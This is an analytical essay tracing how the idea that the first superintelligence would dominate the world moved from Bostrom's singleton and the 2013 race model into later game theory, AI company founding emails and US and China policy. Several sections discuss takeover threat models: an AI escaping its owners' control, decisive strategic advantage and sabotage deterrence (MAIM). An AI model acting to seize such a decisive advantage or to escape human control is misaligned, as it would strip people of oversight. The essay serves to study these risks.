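People on the mailing lists had to argue that the first superintelligence would decide the outcome for everyone, but academic writers could soon cite the claim instead. Nick Bostrom introduced terms for it, and he and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute built a mathematical model that assumed it. Later researchers applied similar models to the United States and China. Some of the newest papers accept the claim but still conclude that countries should not race.

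### The idea of a singleton

In 2002 Bostrom published some informal remarks about a world with a single supreme decision-maker, which he later wrote up in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). He defined a singleton as a decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It can therefore solve problems that rival powers may not, including arms races. The drawback is that everyone depends on one system. If a country ruins its economy, its people can leave or copy a more successful neighbour, but people under a bad singleton have no neighbour to move to or copy.

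Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually. Citing Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that a group might create one after gaining a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. Public support for one might also grow gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is not an argument for racing. Even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would count as one, as would a world government that permanently stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. He added that people might share the benefits of technology more equally if they created a singleton before any group had a decisive lead.

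### How speed creates a lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how far ahead the leading AI project might get. He first looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both developed. The second country was about 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on long-range missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several warheads.

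A takeoff lasting days or weeks is shorter than nearly all these gaps, so the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other began. A takeoff lasting decades is much longer than any of them, so several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff lasted months.

One project can gain a large lead over another even when their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before the other. Each AI needs nine months to reach a "crossover point", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and another three months to become a strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but its rival does not reach the crossover point until month 15, by which time the leader could have disabled it.

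Bostrom illustrated the sudden acceleration with a simple model in which outside work alone doubles an AI's ability every 18 months. From the crossover point, the AI's own growing efforts add to that work, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and ability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He acknowledged that nobody knew the actual shape of this curve and that a slow takeoff remained possible.

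KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online discussion of the chapter. She pointed out that before the crossover point most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would account for only a modest fraction of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize the world's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

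### Cooperation and delay in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom did not conclude that a careful team should hurry. He expected governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought they might regulate or outlaw civilian work once they believed in the danger. They could watch the few richest projects fairly easily. Stopping everybody would be harder because AI research required only a personal computer. But most capable researchers left a trail of papers, conference talks and forum posts.

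He also thought countries could cooperate without being able to monitor one another, because a joint project funded by many of them would have a good chance of beating rivals that had to stay small and secret. Hibbard had made a similar argument in 2003. The main difficulty was trust. When President Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

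One of Bostrom's suggestions may help explain why early work paid so little attention to governments. He reasoned that private individuals can do most to reduce the risk if powerful states remain largely unaware of it, or if early activists influence how those states get involved. Activists might therefore plan mainly for such cases, even if they thought states were more likely to end up in charge. This makes sense for one small group, but if everyone in a small field follows the advice, nobody prepares for states taking charge, even if they all consider that more likely.

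Bostrom also criticised the argument that slowing research is futile because somebody else will do it. He observed that scientists almost never say this when a government offers them more money, although the argument would apply equally well to increased funding. Even if every feasible technology eventually arrives, people can influence when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

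Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk to show why timing matters. A "state risk" grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A "step risk" comes from a transition and depends mostly on how well people have prepared for it. He thought a ten-year delay would add very little state risk under present conditions but might give people much better ways to control a superintelligence.

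As an invented example, suppose that all other existential dangers add up to 1% per decade, and that ten more years of research would cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 15%. Going ahead now carries a 20% risk. Waiting carries

1% + (99% × 15%) ≈ 15.9%

This calculation assumes that everybody waits, so it does not address Yudkowsky's objection that only the careful projects would wait. According to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom did warn elsewhere in the book of a "race dynamic" in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning.

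### A mathematical race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled this dynamic. The paper introduced the model's premise in only one sentence. It cited I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers for the claim that the first true AIs would probably be extremely powerful, and Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, among other works, for the danger.

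The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the teams' enmity, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

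Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

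Take two teams with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. Team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A slightly lower level would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also make the AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At 0.5, these effects cancel out. Team A wins, with a 50% risk of disaster.

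If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number. Team A chooses 0.35 and wins, with a 65% risk.

If both teams know everything, A knows that B would rather take a huge risk than lose. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. B can only equal that score by taking no precautions. Team A still wins, but the risk is now 80%.

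Knowledge can also make people safer. If A had a capability of 0.9 and B had 0.3, A could choose a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind B, and the risk would be 40%. But most pairs of teams are closer in capability. The average gap is one third, so the average risk is 67% when everyone knows everything. The table gives average risks for *µ* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
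|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. When teams know nothing, adding teams also lowers each one's chance of winning, so a team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Enmity makes losing more painful, which gives a team more reason to take risks.

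There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the average risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Some of the results follow almost directly from the premises. Enmity is the only reason to hurry, so if it is zero, every team chooses complete safety. Only the first AI matters, so nobody can catch up later and no group of AIs can restrain another. No team can stop, and no government can intervene, although a LessWrong reader suggested adding a regulator to the model in *AI arms race*. Most importantly, a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, so a team that sees extinction and second place as equally bad will take enormous risks to come first.

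The finding about knowledge is less obvious, and it creates a problem for arms control, since inspectors who show each side how close the other is could make both more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging projects and considering agreements that would let teams escape the equilibrium, and they did not advise anyone to race.

### From the model to policy

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to scientific publishing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If the leading developers publish their methods, their rivals stay close behind, so the leaders have less time to spare for safety. But openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods, which can make every project less dangerous.

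Bostrom then worked with two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, on what governments should want from AI policy. Their paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), listed a race among the ways countries might catastrophically fail to coordinate. Developers in a race might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and reject controls that use too much computing power. The paper recommended stronger international institutions and norms of cooperation.

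It also suggested that people might prefer a path of development that gives "some actor" a decisive strategic advantage. That actor could use its lead to stabilise the world in an emergency, for instance by taking control of a dangerous technology. The idea of a decisive advantage had begun as a prediction about AI, and here it became something policymakers might want. This has some logic, because a leader with no close rivals can be careful without being overtaken. But every country would prefer to be that leader, and a country that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to race or attack.

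In 2022 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager circulated a draft about races for risky technologies, and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it in 2024. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they studied how the danger depends on what rivals know about one another. The rivals in their model were countries, as in most of the later models.

### The same premise and the opposite advice

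Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum opposed a race partly because they doubted that the winner would dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argued that this premise makes a race self-defeating.

A superintelligence would have to overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons to provide such an advantage. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If its spies could steal the research, the rival might keep up instead of attacking, so good security would make an attack more likely. On this premise, losing control of the machine would also be extremely dangerous, because it could defeat any army. The few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government,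 even in a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman gave an example in which a government would still race. American officials believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China can control it. They go ahead because that is the smaller risk. Holding back becomes the better choice if an agreement with inspections reduces the chance of China building one to below 10%.

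They argued that a race generally resembles a "trust dilemma". Suppose that two countries each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, but their argument requires this order.) A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

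The argument depends on governments seeing the danger. A president who doubts that anyone could lose control of AI and would welcome more power at home might value winning alone at far more than 10. Katzke and Futerman also expected that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks harder now that companies sell access to many of their most capable general models.

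Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, produced a model that can support either side. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of developing AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. A country that proceeds carefully has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

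(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and mutual restraint becomes stable when *c* is larger than the left-hand side. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A danger worth 1 leads both countries to accelerate, whereas with a danger worth 4 neither has a reason to accelerate alone.

But a country in this model should accelerate if it expects its rival to, however high *c* is. This follows from how the researchers wrote the payoffs. Once one country accelerates, both incur the full *c*, so the other gains no safety by holding back.

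In a version with many rounds, countries also earn money from ordinary AI until somebody develops AGI. Suppose *c* is 1 in the example above and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Mutual restraint is then stable if a careful country earns at least 0.16 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance rises to 50%, it has to earn at least 1.4 more. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. But if investors reward the faster developer, commercial profits push countries towards a race from the start.

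Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed the limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. In their model, a country gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses removes the risk. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, *σ*, and when it is high, racing does less to improve a country's chances.

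The table gives the values of *C*, calculated from the paper's formulas, at which the best strategy changes for two equally capable countries. The last row assumes a smaller risk from racing, which in this model also means a smaller gain in speed.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
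|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the winner gets everything. If *C* is below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they can either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever its rival does. The 2013 model in effect set *C* at 0, because a disaster was no worse than losing to a hated rival. A government that thinks human extinction is at least twice as bad as victory is good would instead choose to pause, provided it trusted its rival to do the same.

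A gap between the countries makes a mutual pause harder to keep. Suppose one country would have an 80% chance of winning if both made the same choice, with the other values as in the first row. The leader would accept a mutual pause at almost any value of *C*, because it is likely to win anyway. The country behind would accept one only if *C* were above about 3.1.

The model makes pausing look better than it would be in practice. In the model, countries that pause still compete to build a superintelligence, and one of them gets it without risk or delay. That outcome is closer to complete safety in the 2013 model than to a ban, which would postpone the benefits and require inspections. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But the basic calculation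 does not depend on who made it, and anyone can repeat it with their own values.

Governments may find those values hard to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, pointed out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. They cited the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, but replied that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. They also thought China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American attempt to win could start the race that Washington feared.

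## How did the assumption shape AI companies and governments?

A model of a race can explain what companies and governments do only if their leaders believe something like its premise. The evidence of what company leaders believe is unusually good, because a lawsuit made public the private messages in which OpenAI's founders planned the organization. The evidence for governments is weaker because it consists mostly of speeches, orders and essays, whose writers were trying to persuade an audience.

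Showing that the early circle influenced a decision requires evidence that the decision maker knew of its ideas and cited them as a reason at the time. A link that meets this test is documented. A link is plausible if there is good evidence for only part of the connection, and unsupported if it rests on similar wording or on one event having followed another. Even a documented reason may not have been necessary for the decision, since a company would try to hire the same engineers whether it feared a rival's superintelligence or a rival's profits.

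### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already knew the early circle, having worked for Goertzel around 2000 and received a $10,000 prize for his research from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch in 2008. He ended his doctoral thesis of that year, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that people should prepare for it carefully. In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century.

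Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the conference, which Thiel funded, and won his backing for DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn also invested, but later than some accounts suggest. He explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

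The contact and the money are documented, but their effect on DeepMind's strategy is less clear. Nothing in this record shows that its investors wanted a monopoly on superintelligence or that its founders opposed regulation. Google, which bought DeepMind in January 2014, also did not need the early circle to interest it in AI. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned his three-person company in December 2012, Google outbid Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind.

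### How OpenAI began

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015. In March he wrote that governments should regulate superhuman AI, and that what happened with the first such machine seemed likely to be very important. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts. Altman had met the first-mover argument before he proposed a company, and he then took it as a reason for government regulation, which Yudkowsky had rejected in 2001.

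*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email that Altman sent on 25 May 2015 to Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf.

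Altman's message condensed the 2001 argument that somebody will build it, so a better group should build it first. He left out the premise that rules mostly slow careful people, and promised to "aggressively support all regulation". In June he mentioned a "regulation letter" that he wanted to release only once the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all." No later message in the collection mentions the letter. Altman had not rejected regulation, but he had put it second to building the lab, which turned out to take up everyone's time.

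Altman's June 2015 plan also combined two strategies that the early circle had usually treated as alternatives. The lab would create "the first general AI" and then use it for "individual empowerment", so that power would be widely spread. He proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. In October he suggested a "Safety Board" as a "second key" for releases, according to TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. The plan's weakness is that it depends on whoever builds the first system choosing to share it, and until they do, a handful of people hold the power.

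In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, a member of the early circle, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The compliment was partly a tease, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning that careless projects would kill everyone, but it is consistent with the records from 2015.

In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that making AI research public might increase the danger, and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist well known for his writing on LessWrong. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, summarised the essay for the others. In a hard takeoff, he wrote, openness would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it neared success, although publishing helped it recruit in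 the meantime.

No other message links an argument from the early blogs so directly to a company's policy. But when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety, and either reason alone would have been enough.

### Money, China and an "AGI dictatorship"

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and accused its leaders of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, along with exclusive access to new chips that might put OpenAI far ahead. He wrote that, with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

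In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says that it and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company because of the cost of computing power. OpenAI chose which emails to publish there to win an argument with Musk, so the selection is not neutral, but the emails date from the time of those discussions. They show two motives that are hard to separate. Like any company competing with Google, OpenAI needed billions of dollars because Google had billions. It wanted to compete with Google because its founders thought the winner might control the future.

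Rivalry with China first appears in the emails on 21 July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. Musk read the Chinese plan as a threat to steal AGI, although OpenAI described it as meant to support farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance.

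By the autumn the founders were negotiating over who would control the new company. Musk wanted control at first. He outlined a later board of about sixteen people, "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, he wrote, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

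The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* paraphrased Sutskever's concern as an AI "dictatorship", but his own wording was narrower. He worried about one person controlling the first general AI system, which is a version of Bostrom's singleton where the single power is a company led by a chief executive.

These messages are strong evidence that the founders took a first-mover effect seriously, since people negotiating over an ordinary software company rarely worry that the chief executive will become a dictator. They also show that the belief damaged trust among colleagues, because if the first mover decides everything, a colleague with a majority of the shares is nearly as alarming as a competitor.

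The belief did not always produce recklessness. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He was treating extinction as far worse than second place, whereas in the 2013 race model a disaster was no worse than a hated rival's success. The same day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that competitors could copy any published algorithm almost immediately. He thought the advantage lay in computing power, data and infrastructure. This view is close to Hanson's in the 2008 debate, but it still led Karpathy to recommend a race for capital.

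Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict concerned only the timing of the suit, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founders' purpose.

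### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that addressed the danger of a race by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

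This was a serious attempt to answer the objection that every careful team has a reason to hurry. It also had large gaps. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it promised nothing if the leader was careless. The trigger also works badly when several rivals are close together. As an invented example, suppose that three projects each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

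1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

None of the three has a better-than-even chance, so the typical trigger would leave OpenAI competing although somebody else would probably succeed.

The Charter also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company could meet that commitment every year without ever having to act on its promise to stop.

It is unclear in 2026 whether OpenAI still holds to the promise. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to publish the Charter as the principles by which its new for-profit corporation would carry out its mission. But Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles without repeating the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems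 "before proceeding further". That expectation is related to the promise but commits the company to less. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the promise and to explain how it would fulfill it.

In his principles, Altman also defends "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases one level of ability at a time and lets society adapt. That strategy makes sense if AI improves gradually and people can correct their mistakes, but it would be little use against a single system that took over within days. OpenAI's official strategy thus relied less on the idea of a sudden, decisive winner, even though the company continued to compete at the frontier.

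OpenAI has sometimes put caution ahead of its competitive position. Not For Private Gain cites trial testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee, that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance.

### Anthropic's bet

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large round of investment, ten years after he, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei took part in the phone call about tool AI.

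Anthropic has given two reasons for building the most capable models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need such systems to study. This reason does not depend on a first-mover effect. The second reason is competitive. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The company called this a "calculated bet".

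The second reason resembles the argument of 2001, but it is a weaker claim and easier to defend. A company near the front can influence customers, laws and the habits of other companies even if no single system decides the outcome. Amodei made a stronger claim about countries in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might take a lead, and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

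Anthropic's early behaviour partly supports both its defenders and its critics. In 2022 it had a version of Claude but kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the AI boom began anyway. One company's restraint gained little time, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Anthropic then released its own models and became a leader in the race.

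Later companies began the same way. Musk started xAI in March 2023, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. According to the 2001 argument, people should help a careful team finish first, but there was no agreed way to decide which team that was. Several groups of founders concluded that it was theirs. They had good reasons to distrust the other companies, but each new company also added a competitor.

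### From an essay to the White House

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, brought the argument to a political audience with a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that companies could then run many millions of copies of an automated researcher, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The chapter on this intelligence explosion opens with a 1965 quotation from I. J. Good.

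Aschenbrenner compared the military result with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons a generation ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army in weeks. Like Kokotajlo in 2019, he thought a small lead in time could have the same effect if AI progressed fast enough. Aschenbrenner concluded that companies should guard their research much more closely, and he expected the American government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028.

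He argued that if the United States had a lead of a year or two, it could use some months of it to pause at the most dangerous stage and make its systems safe. It could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits. Drexler had recommended much the same to the democracies in 1986. Both plans depend on whoever is ahead slowing down when doing so feels most dangerous.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the timing alone does not show that the commissioners got the idea from him.

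The evidence is better that Vice President J. D. Vance encountered ideas from this tradition. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China can end in human extinction. Asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. Even after reading a warning against a race, he hesitated to leave it because of the rivalry with China.

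The government's public position was firmer. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he thought would hold companies back. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where an AI's goals do not fully match what people want.

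All this differs from the early circle's reasoning about regulation, despite the resemblance. *Winning the Race* is mainly about whose chips, models and standards the rest of the world will use, which is a contest for market share. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wanted to win that race, but in August 2025 he rejected the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. He pointed out that the leading models were all performing about equally well.

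The government's policy on chips is further evidence. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue, and officials wrote the rules the following month. The H200 is much more powerful than the chip that earlier US rules were written to allow. A president who believed that the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to sell his main rival the means to build it. He might if he saw AI as an industry in which the US benefits from having customers who depend on its chips.

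### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accepted more of the old premise but drew a different conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They distinguished two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country win most conflicts, for instance by using a cyberweapon to suddenly destroy a rival's infrastructure, but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear deterrence too, for instance if an AI could locate every missile submarine or design an impenetrable missile defence.

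"Superintelligence Strategy" compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Because rivals can foresee this, the paper argues, no great power will let another try to gain that position. A rival would also have reason to act if it expected the project to lose control of its AI. It could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

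To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to agree on what would provoke each level of response, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also wanted to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists, partly through features that report a chip's location. Hibbard had proposed in 2003 to control dangerous AI through its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed voluntary industry pauses in a sentence, arguing that governments would still see AI as a means to military dominance.

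The proposal treats restraint between hostile powers as possible, which many in the early circle had doubted. It relies on threats instead of a treaty, so it doesn't depend on governments keeping their word. But like a treaty, it requires each country to know how far its rival has got, and both to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. Otherwise one side may bomb an ordinary data centre or fail to notice a real bid for dominance.

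MAIM also depends on the speed of takeoff. If a project needs three months to go from unremarkable to unstoppable and its rival needs six months to notice and respond, the rival can't credibly threaten to stop it. If the rise takes twenty years and several countries keep pace, no single project justifies the risk of war. Deterrence works best between these extremes, when one project could gain a decisive lead but rivals would have time to interrupt it.

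### Was the race with China a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had largely persuaded themselves that they were in a race with China. He did not deny that the two countries compete over AI, but he questioned the claim that both governments were racing to build a superintelligence first because the winner would dominate the world. American executives and commentators often made this claim, but he found little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing that goal. Their plans concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, and American export controls had left Chinese companies short of chips.

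The assumption that China was already racing the United States to build AI was useful to people who wanted to avoid regulation, since any rule could look like help for China. The assumption could also be self-fulfilling. If Washington announces that it will use AI to dominate and cuts off China's access to chips, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing even if they weren't before.

Musk's email of July 2017 fits this account well, because he treated an industrial plan as a threat to AGI within a day of its publication. An imaginary race has had real consequences before. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned against a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs soon suggested that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles during the decade.

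The reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, and its armed forces plan to use AI widely. DeepSeek's founder describes AGI as his company's goal, and the head of the technology company Alibaba said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence. A government can also keep its most important military plans secret. Even if China only follows closely behind, it could overtake a country that stopped.

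Both sides have good evidence because they are partly talking about different things. The commercial and military rivalry is well established, but a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first is not, and a strategy based on the first-mover effect depends mostly on whether such a project exists. Under the payoffs Katzke and Futerman used, the United States should race only if it is at least eight-ninths sure that China will. China's wish to sell more AI does not justify that much confidence, but it does mean that an American halt would need some form of inspection, because a rival's intentions can change once it could take the lead.

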